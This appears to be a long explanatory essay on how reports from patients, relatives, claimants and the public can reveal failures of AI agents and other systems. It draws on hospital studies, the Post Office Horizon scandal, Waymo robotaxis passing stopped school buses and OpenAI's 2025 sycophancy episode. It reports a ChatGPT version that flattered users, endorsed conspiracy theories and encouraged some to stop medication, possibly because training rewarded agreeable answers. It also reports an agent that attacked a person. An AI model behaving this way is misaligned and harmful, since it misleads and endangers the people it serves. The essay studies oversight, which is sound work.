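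*When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 24,239 hospital visits and nearly 190,000 answers. It reports that 6.9% of children with a worried caregiver went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others.

Some of this difference arose because the worried caregivers' children were already more obviously ill. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal by two emergency doctors, gives the figures after adjustment for age, urgency on arrival, vital signs and several other factors. The odds of intensive care were then 72% higher when caregivers were worried, with a plausible range of 40% to 111%. Worry was no longer linked to death, but so few children died that the study could have missed even a large effect.

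Caregivers expressed worry in 4,721 of the visits, and 6.9% of those children, about 326, went to intensive care. In the other 19,518 visits, 1.8% did, or about 351. Caregivers had therefore voiced worry about roughly 48% of the children who went to intensive care, a sensitivity far higher than any phone line is likely to achieve. Even so, a hospital relying on parents alone would have had no warning about the other half.

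In 1,898 cases, a child had both a worried caregiver and an abnormal vital sign. The worry came first in 19% of them, by a median of 7.3 hours. This Australian figure is much lower than the 81% of Martha's Rule calls in which the score would not have triggered a review, partly because it leaves out worried caregivers whose children never had an abnormal reading. Another reason is that under Martha's Rule, relatives usually ring only when they think staff aren't responding, which is less likely when the patient's readings are plainly alarming.

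The Melbourne study is limited because it took place at one hospital and two-thirds of eligible visits had no recorded answer to the question. It also didn't adjust for long-term illness, which might make a parent more anxious and a child more likely to need intensive care. A more serious problem is that a parent's worry may have helped to cause the admission it seems to predict, because staff followed the usual escalation procedures when a parent said yes, and doctors decide who goes to intensive care.

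The results of a Finnish study were very different. In *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026) asked the parents of 2,375 children arriving at an emergency department how worried they were. Of the 567 children who turned out to be severely ill, 91% had a moderately or very worried parent, but so did more than 80% of the children who were not severely ill.

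HealthDay's *Parents' gut feelings best help doctors detect and treat serious illness among children* (2026) reported that nine in ten children with worried parents were seriously ill. This confuses precision with sensitivity, since nine in ten was the share of severely ill children whose parents were worried. About 516 severely ill children and 1,492 others had worried parents, so only about 26% of the children with worried parents were severely ill. Since 24% of all the children were severely ill, a parent's worry gave the doctor almost no information.

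The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal, because nearly every parent who brings a child to an emergency department is worried. When the Finnish researchers asked whether the child was particularly ill or something was seriously wrong, the question identified only 49% of the severely ill children, but it also wrongly flagged far fewer of the rest (27%). Public hospitals in New South Wales now have to ask whether a child is getting worse. Hoffman reports in *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* that their guidance tells staff not to ask merely whether the parent is worried.

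The same trade-off applies to a text message from an insurer. Most people refused coverage would answer yes to "Are you unhappy with this decision?" Far fewer would answer yes to "Does this letter name the wrong treatment?", but most of those answers would be worth checking.

### Who knows what normal looks like?

Parents are useful witnesses because they know how their child usually behaves. In *How patients in general practice voice and value their gut feelings about health*, one parent recalls, "It was not him, not like his usual self." A parent has known the child for years and may have been at the bedside for hours, while the nurse may have first met the child that morning.

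Even so, relatives don't always speak up, and staff don't always write down what they hear. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns About Acute Deterioration* followed 12 hospital patients whose early warning scores showed they were seriously unwell. The notes recorded a relative's concern for only one of them.

We can't assume that the 29% precision of relatives' calls would also hold for claimants reporting a claims agent's errors. A claimant knows her own case, so she should be good at spotting a wrong fact. But she may encounter the agent only once and see only a letter from it. With no earlier refusals to compare, she should be poor at spotting an overly strict judgement.

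To match that figure, wrongly refused claimants would have to be twice as likely to call as correctly refused ones. If 10% of the 60 wrongly refused people and 5% of the 300 others called each week, six of the 21 calls would be justified, or 29%. That difference in call rates seems achievable if the letter lists the facts behind the decision, but unlikely if it says only "not covered".

An insurer can also tolerate lower precision than a hospital, because a fault in the agent that caused one wrongful refusal may have caused dozens of others, whereas a hospital call usually helps one patient. At 17% precision and half an hour per call, the insurer's reviewer spends about three hours on calls for each wrongful refusal she finds.

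Some people affected by agents do know what is normal. If an insurer has paid for a woman's monthly infusion for two years, a sudden refusal will stand out. So will a benefit payment that falls by a third when the recipient's circumstances haven't changed, or a repeat prescription that arrives with a different dose. The volunteers who maintain Matplotlib know from years of handling contributions that people don't usually publish a thousand words about having their code rejected.

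People who deal with an agent on behalf of many others may be even better placed to spot failures. A hospital billing clerk might send an insurer's agent hundreds of claims a month. If the agent starts refusing a treatment it has always paid for, she could notice within days, long before any single patient had reason to suspect a pattern. Welfare advisers and insurance brokers also see many cases. An operator should give all of them the urgent number too, but remember that a hospital wants its bills paid and may see every refusal as a mistake.

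The insurer can copy the NHS by recording, for every call, who rang, whether they were right, and whether its own monitoring had already flagged the case. After a few months, it would know whether brokers or claimants find more of the faults its software misses.

If an agent has been too strict since its first day, a claimant who has never dealt with another will think its strictness is normal. People can also misjudge things they are familiar with, as the Colorado drivers did when they overestimated Uber's share of their fares. An insurer could give customers a more reliable comparison by printing the recent history beside any refusal: "We paid for this treatment in March, April and May."

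## What do patient and public reports add, and how many are false?

A claimant who has already had her operation and paid for it herself can no longer benefit from an urgent line, but she can help later claimants by reporting what went wrong to the insurer or a shared database. Incident reports like hers are worth collecting if they contain information missing from the operator's records and if staff can tell which ones are accurate. Hospital researchers have tested this by asking patients what happened and comparing their answers with their medical notes.

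### Incidents that never reach the records

In a Massachusetts comparison from 2003, physicians looked for adverse events (harm caused by medical care) in the records of 998 hospital patients and in interviews with the same patients 6 to 12 months after they went home. They found at least one in 23% of the interviews but only 11% of the records. The records showed 11 serious events that better care could have prevented. The interviews added another 21 that were missing from the records, and in nine of those the symptoms began after the patient had left the hospital. A claims agent's log has a similar gap, because it ends with the letter and doesn't include harm that appears later.

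People may misremember what happened up to a year earlier. Armitage, Moore and Reynolds avoided this problem in *Patient-reported safety incidents as a new source of patient safety data* (2018) by having trained staff question 329 patients on nine wards of an English hospital during their stay. The patients described 68 events that qualified as safety incidents. The researchers found eight of these in the case notes, five in staff incident reports and two in the files of the hospital's advice service, so at least 53 were in none of these records.

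Ordinary hospital records are easy to improve on, but Khan, Coffey and colleagues (2017), in *Families as Partners in Hospital Error and Adverse Event Surveillance*, compared families' reports with a much better source. On children's wards at four American hospitals, research nurses and doctors read every patient's notes daily, collected the hospital's incident reports and surveyed staff about mistakes. Research assistants also interviewed 717 parents and other caregivers, once a week and before the child went home. Two physicians then independently judged each suspected incident.

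All the sources together identified 179 confirmed errors. Families reported 39 of them, including 19 that no other source contained. They also reported 33 of the 113 adverse events, including eight that were otherwise unknown. In one of the eight, a mother found her baby choking with a swaddling wrap around the baby's neck, and the nurse didn't suction the baby's airway when the mother asked.

Adding the families' reports raised the number of known errors by 16% and the number of adverse events by 10%. The gain was modest, but the researchers had read every chart, and few hospitals can pay for that. At the three hospitals that supplied their incident reports, staff had filed reports on five of 111 errors, while families had reported 25. Likewise, an insurer that waits for its clerks to log mistakes would have far more to learn from claimants than one that rechecks every refusal.

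When interviewed, 26% of these families reported something. Khan and colleagues contrast this with 9% in an earlier study that used written surveys and 0.04% for a hotline and website that two other hospitals tried.

Parents who hadn't finished high school reported errors at about a fifth of the rate of those who had been to college, after adjustment for other differences. It seems more likely that these parents noticed fewer errors or felt less able to report them than that their children received better care. Anyone who uses pooled reports to compare groups has to allow for reporting gaps this large.

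### Mistakes that patients find in their own notes

Patients can also check what staff have written about them. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling. About two in five of those patients called the mistake serious.

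One patient found a tenfold dosing error in a note that another doctor was using for an infusion. Another found that a summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes but the detailed laboratory report listed three, which changed the treatment options. A pianist who had seen a doctor about hand pain found a note recording no such pain. Of the 356 very serious mistakes that patients described clearly enough to classify, 23 were notes that seemed to be about somebody else.

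Nobody checked these mistakes against other evidence. Only 22% of the people invited answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to take part. But even if nobody else had found one, the 4,830 who did would be 3.5% of everyone invited.

Many of the mistakes would be easy to confirm, since a doctor can open the laboratory report and count the nodes. An insurer could let claimants check for mistakes too, by showing them the whole file its agent used. A letter lists only the facts the agent relied on, but the file might show that the agent attached another patient's scan to the claim and ignored the claimant's own.

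In a survey that AHRQ PSNet summarises, only about half of the patients and families who saw a serious mistake in their notes reported it. Some of the others had no clear way to do so.

### Side effects that patients report themselves

Since 2005, patients in the United Kingdom have been able to report suspected side effects directly to the Yellow Card scheme, which the medicines regulator runs. A 2011 evaluation by Anthony Avery and colleagues compared 5,180 patient reports with 20,949 from health professionals over two years. Patients typically described three reactions per report and professionals two. Patients were also more likely to explain how a reaction had affected their lives.

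The regulator looks for potential signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that occur together in the reports more often than expected by chance. When the researchers added the patients' reports to the professionals', they found 47 new potential signals of serious reactions. Some others disappeared, because extra reports also change how often a pair is expected by chance, but the gains outnumbered the losses. A potential signal needs further investigation, which may show that the drug is harmless.

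Patient reports may be especially useful for finding effects that doctors seldom record. By September 2021, the scheme had received more than 30,000 reports of changes to periods or unexpected bleeding after COVID-19 vaccination. In October 2022, the European Medicines Agency recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a possible side effect of the two mRNA vaccines.

Patients can copy a drug's name from the packet, but people harmed by an AI agent usually can't name the agent. A similar scheme for agents would therefore need operators to add the agent's name and version to each report.

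### Real problems that clinicians don't count

Clinicians judge that many patient reports do not describe safety incidents. In a large study, *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety of hospital care?* (O'Hara, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018), researchers asked 2,471 patients on 33 English wards whether anything about their care had concerned them. The patients made 1,155 reports, and clinicians judged that 406 of them (35%) described patient safety incidents.

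The figure was higher in other studies, at 44% for Armitage and colleagues (68 of 155 reports) and 52% for the safety concerns that Khan and colleagues reviewed (50 of 97). *Patient safety in primary care* reports that Zhu and colleagues surveyed 2,582 patients about negative effects of hospital care, and that physicians classified 71% of the cases as adverse events.

The other reports were not necessarily false. O'Hara's reviewers saw only the patient's words, so they could judge whether an event, as described, met the official definition, but not whether it had happened. The definition requires an unintended or unexpected event that harmed a patient or could have. Among reports about medication, 83% met it, compared with 6% of those about the ward environment, such as noise at night.

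Some of the rejected reports look important. A partially sighted man worried that staff would leave him behind in a fire, because nobody had explained the procedure and he couldn't get past the rails on his bed. Another patient said full bedpans had stood in the toilets for hours. Neither report counted as an incident. O'Hara and colleagues also asked a panel of patient volunteers to categorize all 1,155 reports, and the panel classified only one as "not a concern".

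Clinicians also disagree with each other. The two clinicians who first read O'Hara's reports agreed on 62% of them, and Khan's pairs of physicians agreed on 68% of the suspected incidents before discussing them.

The wording of the question matters here, as it does when hospitals ask parents whether they are worried. Khan's interviewers first explained what a safety event was, while O'Hara's asked about any concern. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 52% and 35%.

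Patients often report more harm from an incident than staff do. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) matched five years of complaints at a large London hospital with its staff incident reports and found 446 events that appeared in both. In 60% of them, the patient described more harm than the staff did. Patients said 78 of the events had caused death or lasting harm, but staff had recorded 69% of those 78 as near misses or as causing little or no harm.

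Staff may play down an event because they fear blame, and an angry patient may blame them unfairly. But some of the difference between their accounts is probably due to timing. Staff usually write a short report soon after the event, while a patient complains later, when she knows how things turned out. Similarly, a claims clerk who logs "refusal issued in error, corrected" may not know that the claimant cancelled her operation in the meantime.

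Complaints also described 582 related problems that staff had not reported. In 123 of the 446 shared events, staff had filed a report only because the patient raised a concern.

### What disappears when staff write the report

In principle, anyone can report to England's national service for recording patient safety events. The service received 804,069 incident reports between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). NHS trusts sent 93.6% of them, and primary care providers, such as GP practices and pharmacies, sent 0.7%. NHS England doesn't publish a separate figure for patients and the public, but their share must be under 6%.

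The gap is particularly wide in general practice. England's 6,235 GP practices recorded 1,554 incidents in those three months, about one for every four practices. SPS's *Nature and type of patient reported safety incidents in primary care*, a summary by an NHS pharmacy service, describes a survey of 1,329 patients in England and Australia in which 5.3% reported an incident in the past year. At that rate, the roughly 60 million people registered with English practices would experience about three million incidents a year. The survey was small and many of the incidents were administrative, but even if the true rate were a hundredth as high, practices would be recording only about one incident in five.

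Most incidents therefore reach the national service in a staff member's words, if at all. NHS England's *The Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* describes research from autumn 2023 in which hospital staff said that colleagues who write up a patient's complaint can lose the patient's own account and then grade the incident wrongly. The write-ups often leave out the emotional effect on the patient and relatives. Staff also pasted in pages of medical records, which hid the main point. Patients found it distressing to have someone else rewrite their experience.

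The public can bypass staff by using a separate online form. NHS England's *Record a patient safety event* says the form is only for national learning, so nobody will investigate the individual case or reply to the person reporting it. Every patient interviewed in the 2023 research wanted at least an acknowledgement.

That research recommended a combined system. When staff recorded an incident, the software would send the patient a linked form to complete in their own words. Patients who didn't want to involve staff could go straight to the form. Both the hospital and the national team would see the completed form. In July 2024, NHS England's FAQ page, *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, said that the next phase of work was due that year and that patients should use the existing form in the meantime.

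An insurer could build the combined system cheaply. Whenever a clerk logs a mistake by the agent, the software could text the claimant a link to describe what happened, and store her description, unedited, beside the clerk's. An AI model could summarise both for a busy reader, as long as the summary links to the originals.

### When the reports are junk

Staff told NHS England they feared large volumes of irrelevant detail, and duplicates that would make a problem look more common than it is. Duplicates seem to be the smaller worry, since only five of the 68 incidents that Armitage and colleagues collected were also in staff reports, and Van Dael and colleagues matched 446 events across 5,265 complaints and more than 81,000 staff reports.

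Volume is a problem, though, as it was for curl, a free software tool that transfers data over the internet. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain it, and in 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments on 31 January 2026. More than 15% of reports had once described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg had said that each report took three or four people half an hour or more. At one real flaw in 20 reports, that meant at least 30 hours of work for each flaw found.

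Stenberg complained about plausible reports invented by AI, which he estimated in mid-2025 made up about a fifth of the total. Most of the rest were wrong too, because people had made honest mistakes or used AI less obviously. Banning machine-written text would therefore have left most of the bad reports in the queue, although many commentators blamed AI. AI tools have also become much better at finding real flaws, and by spring 2026 Stenberg was describing a flood of reports that were often good but that his team still had to read.

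Public bodies received automated submissions before today's language models existed. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A college student had used software to send 7.7 million of them under invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to it.

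Many of those comments repeated the same stock phrases, which made them easier to detect. A model can now write each one differently. Suppose someone sends the claims insurer 1,000 invented reports in a week when 18 real people write in. Checking the fakes alone would take 500 hours, at half an hour each.

### Keeping fakes out without losing real reports

Curl responded to bad reports by removing the reward. This works when money attracts the bad reports, and an insurer that pays nothing for incident reports gives strangers little reason to invent them. But the insurer can't remove the reward from a complaint, because the claimant wants the money the insurer may owe her. Removing the reward also doesn't stop a rival or someone with a grudge, who doesn't need to be paid to file a false report.

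The American comments show that asking for a name achieves very little, because anyone can type somebody else's. Checking a passport or a bank login is much more effective, but it deters people who depend on the organisation they are reporting. About 55% of the patients NHS England interviewed mentioned fear that speaking up would affect their care. In its small survey, 15 people were happy for their care team to see their name with the report, and five wanted the team to receive it without knowing who sent it. A compulsory identity check would also exclude people who have no documents.

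NHS England's public form asks reporters to leave out names, dates of birth and hospital numbers. This protects their privacy, but nobody can ask them a follow-up question or easily tell whether one person has sent 500 reports.

Proof of personhood is a compromise in which an issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person and gives her a digital credential. She can show a website that she holds one without revealing who she is, and the website can limit how many reports it accepts from each holder. Chan and colleagues discuss a similar idea for agents, in which the credential shows only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A claimant's AI assistant could use such a credential to report a failure for her, and the website could still stop one spammer from posing as a thousand claimants.

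But a real person can still lie or rent out their credential. People without the right documents or a smartphone would need another way to report. A limit on reports would affect some of the best-informed reporters, such as a welfare adviser who helps 40 people a month, so the website would need to give them a separate account.

The evidence an operator asks for can be easy or very hard to provide. A claimant can easily give her claim number, because it is printed on her letter, and the insurer can match it with a real refusal in a fraction of a second. That check alone would stop most of the 1,000 fakes. Someone who received an agent's email can forward the original. Someone an agent phoned may have no proof, but if she gives her number and the time of the call, the operator can look for the call in the agent's log.

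The operator shouldn't require its own records to confirm the failure. About half of the errors that families reported to Khan and colleagues were missing from the medical record. A hospital that accepted only reports supported by its notes would have rejected the ones that contained new information.

Automated sorting can handle any volume, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the insurer's 1,000 fakes but also 10% of the 18 real reports. Staff would then have about ten fakes and 16 real reports to read, which would take 13 hours instead of 509. Losing two real reports a week may be acceptable if the faults repeat, because someone else will probably report the same one, but not if one of the two concerns a rare and dangerous failure.

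The filter should look for checkable facts, such as a claim number, a date or a named treatment, and must not judge reports by their style. Somebody who writes poorly, or whose first language isn't the insurer's, has good reason to ask an AI model for help. If half of the claimants do so, a filter that rejects anything that reads like a model's work will reject half of the real reports, and these will come from the people who already struggle most to be heard. The filter should move doubtful reports down the queue without deleting them.

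NHS England already combines software and people in a related task, removing personal details from reports to the national service. A machine-learning model does this with fixed rules as a backup, and staff make the final checks and correct the model's mistakes.

An operator also needs to know how many real reports its filter rejects. The insurer could estimate this by mixing 100 old reports that it knows to be real into the incoming ones and counting how many get through. If the filter rejects ten of them, it is turning away roughly 10% of real reports. Reading a random sample of the rejects won't reveal this during a flood, because only two of the 992 rejected reports in the example are real, and a sample of 50 would probably contain neither.

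## Does anyone act, and in time?

Once a sound report passes the filter, someone has to decide whether one report is enough to act on. The claims agent wrongly refuses 12 people a day. If one in 20 of them reports it, the insurer gets 0.6 sound reports a day. The first arrives after 1.7 working days on average, when the agent has harmed about 20 people. If the insurer waits for five reports, that takes a little over eight working days on average and the agent harms about 100 people, or about 20 more for each extra report.

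False reports are a reason to read each report instead of waiting for their number to rise, at least until there are too many to read. Claimants whom the agent correctly refuses send about three unsound reports a day, whether or not the agent has a fault. The fault raises the daily number of reports from 3 to 3.6. If the insurer only counts reports, the extra ones take about 33 working days to add up to twice the usual chance variation, and by then the agent has wrongly refused about 400 people. If a reviewer checks each report against the file, she finds the first sound one in under two days, and this takes her about nine hours a week.

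The reviewer will sometimes be wrong too. Suppose she confirms one unsound report in ten. If she pauses some of the agent's refusals after every report she confirms, she will do so needlessly about three times a fortnight. She could instead wait for two confirmed reports about the same hospital group within a week. With ten groups of equal size, needless pauses would then fall to about one every five weeks, but a fault that affects one group's patients would run for 3.3 days instead of 1.7 and harm 40 people instead of 20. That may be acceptable if a pause is very disruptive, but if it only means holding a few letters overnight, one report should be enough.

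A delay in reading reports can easily do more harm than requiring several reports before acting. If an insurer needs only one report but takes ten working days to open it, the agent harms about 140 people, which is more than if the insurer waited for five reports and acted on the day the fifth arrived.

### After the family has called

Hospitals have had trouble sustaining quick responses. In the review by Déom and colleagues, the later studies (11 of the 35) often described delayed or uncertain responses after a patient or relative called. The review counts studies rather than calls, so it doesn't show how often responses were late. Reliable responses depended on protected time, a dedicated team and continued support from managers. Schemes weakened when they had no local champion or relied on ward staff who were already overstretched.

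A hospital can launch a phone line by putting up a poster, but it has to pay every year for someone who is free to answer. An insurer would also be tempted to save money on staffing. If it gives the urgent line to a claims manager who also has a target for closing claims, callers will have to wait.

Staff attitudes also affect what happens after a call. Some staff in the reviewed studies worried that the outside team would overturn the ward's plans, and in two studies nurses feared repercussions for themselves if a family in their care called. In another study, nurses used the direct line as a workaround to get an urgent review. If an insurer's own clerks start calling the claimants' number, that is a sign that the staff route isn't working.

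### Wards that received patients' reports

*Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* (Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues, 2017) tested whether wards become safer when staff receive reports from patients. It randomly assigned 33 wards in five English hospitals either to carry on as usual or to use a scheme called Patient Reporting and Action for a Safe Environment (PRASE). Patients answered a questionnaire about safety and could describe particular concerns. Staff on the PRASE wards then received a summary, met to agree an action plan and tried to carry it out. They repeated the process six months later.

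No ward dropped out, and 86% of the patients approached took part. But the scheme had no significant effect after 6 or 12 months on the proportion of patients free of common harms, such as falls and pressure ulcers, or on patients' own ratings of safety.

One explanation is that many wards never carried out their plans. The wards that followed the scheme most closely improved most, although well-run wards might have improved anyway. The measures may also have missed some improvements, since a ward can stop leaving full bedpans in its toilets without having fewer falls.

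*The Patient Feedback Response Framework* (Sheard, Marsh and colleagues, 2017) studied the PRASE wards' meetings. Most staff believed they should respond to what patients told them, but many lacked the authority or resources. A ward sister, for instance, can't change the pharmacy's opening hours when patients complain about late medicine. Staff also often got no help from other departments.

In the PRASE trial, patients' reports went to people who often couldn't act on them, so the trial doesn't show that such reports are useless. Each ward also had to change the habits of dozens of people, whereas one engineer can correct the claims agent for everyone. But if reports about the agent go to a call centre that can only apologise, instead of to that engineer, the insurer will have the same problem as the wards.

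### When a concern becomes a complaint

Déom and colleagues also found that some staff reframed families' concerns as complaints. When this happens, staff defend what they did and a separate office writes a reply, instead of someone checking on the patient.

*Why do systems for responding to concerns and complaints so often fail patients, families and healthcare staff?* (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2021) attributes some poor responses to the procedures themselves, even when the staff following them meant well. It draws on 88 interviews in six English NHS organisations, with people who had raised concerns and people who had handled them. The procedures worked well for simple problems that fitted a category, but badly for problems that were complex or involved several departments.

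A claimant might write that her letter says "not covered" although the hospital sent two pages of codes. If a complaints handler files this as a coverage dispute, reopens the claim, gets it paid and closes the case within the target time, the office has succeeded by its own measures. But pages will still go missing from other people's claims, because nobody was responsible for finding out why one was missing from hers.

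The insurer could fix this by adding a question to the handler's form: "Could the same thing have happened to anyone else?" Unless the answer is clearly no, the case should stay open until someone who understands the agent has looked at it.

### The Post Office's helpline

The worst example of a channel that didn't lead to action comes from the United Kingdom and involved ordinary software rather than an AI agent. From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in Horizon could show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible for them.

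Sub-postmasters could ring a helpline, and Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang it 91 times. But many callers later recalled that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having the problem. A sub-postmaster alone in a branch had no way to check this, and some began to doubt themselves. In May 2009, the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and that year a group of sub-postmasters founded a campaign. Their legal case led a High Court judge to find in December 2019 that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

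People noticed the failure, knew whom to call and called repeatedly, but the recipient trusted the records they were disputing and kept them from learning about each other. An operator can easily prevent the second problem by telling each person who reports a failure how many others have reported something similar. It may prefer not to, which is a good reason for a regulator or a shared database to hold the same count.

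### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

In Austin, Texas, the people who reported an AI system had much better evidence. Waymo's robotaxis were passing school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal there. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who did this. *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (FOX 7 Austin) reports that the district released video of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025. The violations were easy to trace because notices went by post to the registered owner, Waymo LLC.

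Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the American vehicle regulator. It had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

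Waymo says its own monitoring found the first such event on 22 September, three days before the first of the 12 citations it linked to the fault. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in these events and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On this account, Waymo detected and diagnosed the fault itself, as supporters of operator-side detection would expect, but took eight weeks from the first event to finish the repair.

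On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo said on 5 November that the updates were in place. The lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Those five violations were weak evidence that the fix had failed, since Waymo was still installing it. A further incident on 1 December, which the district described to Reuters (report carried by Claims Journal, 2025), was stronger evidence.

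Waymo refused to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding school buses. The district's police chief said that the company disagreed with its risk assessment and "respectfully declined", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The district couldn't compel it, and neither could the city, because Austin's officials are forbidden from regulating autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The same article describes a police officer who was able to move a single driverless car at an emergency, getting in and driving it out of the way within a minute and a half of arriving.

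### What the regulators did

A media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, 25 days after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no complaints from the public or reports from the manufacturer. The agency reasoned that there had probably been similar incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

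The Austin letter then gave the regulator something specific to ask about. On 24 November, the head of its defects office cited the 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times and whether it would recall the software (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The timing suggests that the questions helped prompt the decision, though the board also had data on how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

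On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded details of every incident from Waymo, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. Waymo had until 20 January to respond, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The request also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and, for complaints, which reporting route each came through. Every regulator of AI agents should ask this, because the answers show how many failures the company would have missed on its own.

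The recall changed nothing on the road because the cars already had the new software. Waymo said the fix was sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars, but two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes a violation on 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove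 past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

This failure differed from the one in the recall, where the software itself had wrongly decided to move. A company can repair one cause and leave another that endangers the same children. The person handling a flag should therefore keep it open until the harm has stopped, even if engineers have released a fix. In Austin, the bus cameras made it possible to check whether the harm had stopped. Without them, the public record might have ended with a completed repair on 17 November.

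On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency knows of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). If so, the problem may have ended months before NHTSA began its formal check, which came almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix.

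### A week for flattery, months for delusions

OpenAI acted faster when ChatGPT users complained in April 2025. A new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April, about a week after releasing it. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was unusually well suited to social media, because it seemed to affect everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. OpenAI could also fix it easily by restoring the previous version.

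OpenAI could have acted sooner. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it went ahead because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have favoured agreeable answers.

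Reports of delusions got a slower response. In May 2025, Rolling Stone published accounts from people whose partners or relatives believed that ChatGPT was revealing spiritual truths to them, and the New York Times described similar cases in June. On 4 August, three months after the first article, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In late October, almost six months after that article, it announced broad changes to address the problem, made with advice from more than 170 clinicians.

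Some of the delay was reasonable. OpenAI couldn't fix the problem by undoing one update, because the delusions had often developed over long conversations. It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a person's illness or only failed to detect it. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million users, that is roughly 560,000 people a week, many of whom would have been ill anyway.

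But the usual channels are also bad at catching these failures. A person who believes that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission won't report it as faulty, and may well give it a thumbs-up. His wife is also affected and can see that something is wrong, but a feedback button inside his app is no use to her. She may never have seen the conversation, and she has no account history to attach to a report.

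In a separate analysis of a Reddit forum, Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that an observer could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. Nobody can tell from such posts how many people came to harm, but they were a reason to ask about harm a year before the newspapers did.

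OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It now uses models to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse. This search is better suited to delusions than a report button because it doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem. It would work even better if a worried relative could request it.

### Why some reports got an answer

OpenAI's quick reversal owed a lot to publicity, but publicity helps popular complaints whether or not they are serious. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and many users protested that they missed the old one. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, though earlier that month it had admitted the model's failures with delusional users. A claimant who is wrongly refused is unlikely to attract public attention, so she needs a channel that works without it.

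In every case, it mattered whether the recipients of a report had the power to act on it. OpenAI could replace its model in days, while the PRASE wards and the city of Austin received sound reports about things they couldn't change. Recipients also need some pressure to use that power. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent but left it running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh.

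Good evidence shifts a dispute from whether a failure happened to how serious it was. Horizon's callers had only their word against the Post Office's records, whereas Austin had video, and Waymo disputed how dangerous the violations were. That is progress, but Waymo's own committee and board judged the risk while the company had an interest in keeping its cars on the road. Someone independent should have made that judgement, at least during the weeks when the fix was unproven.

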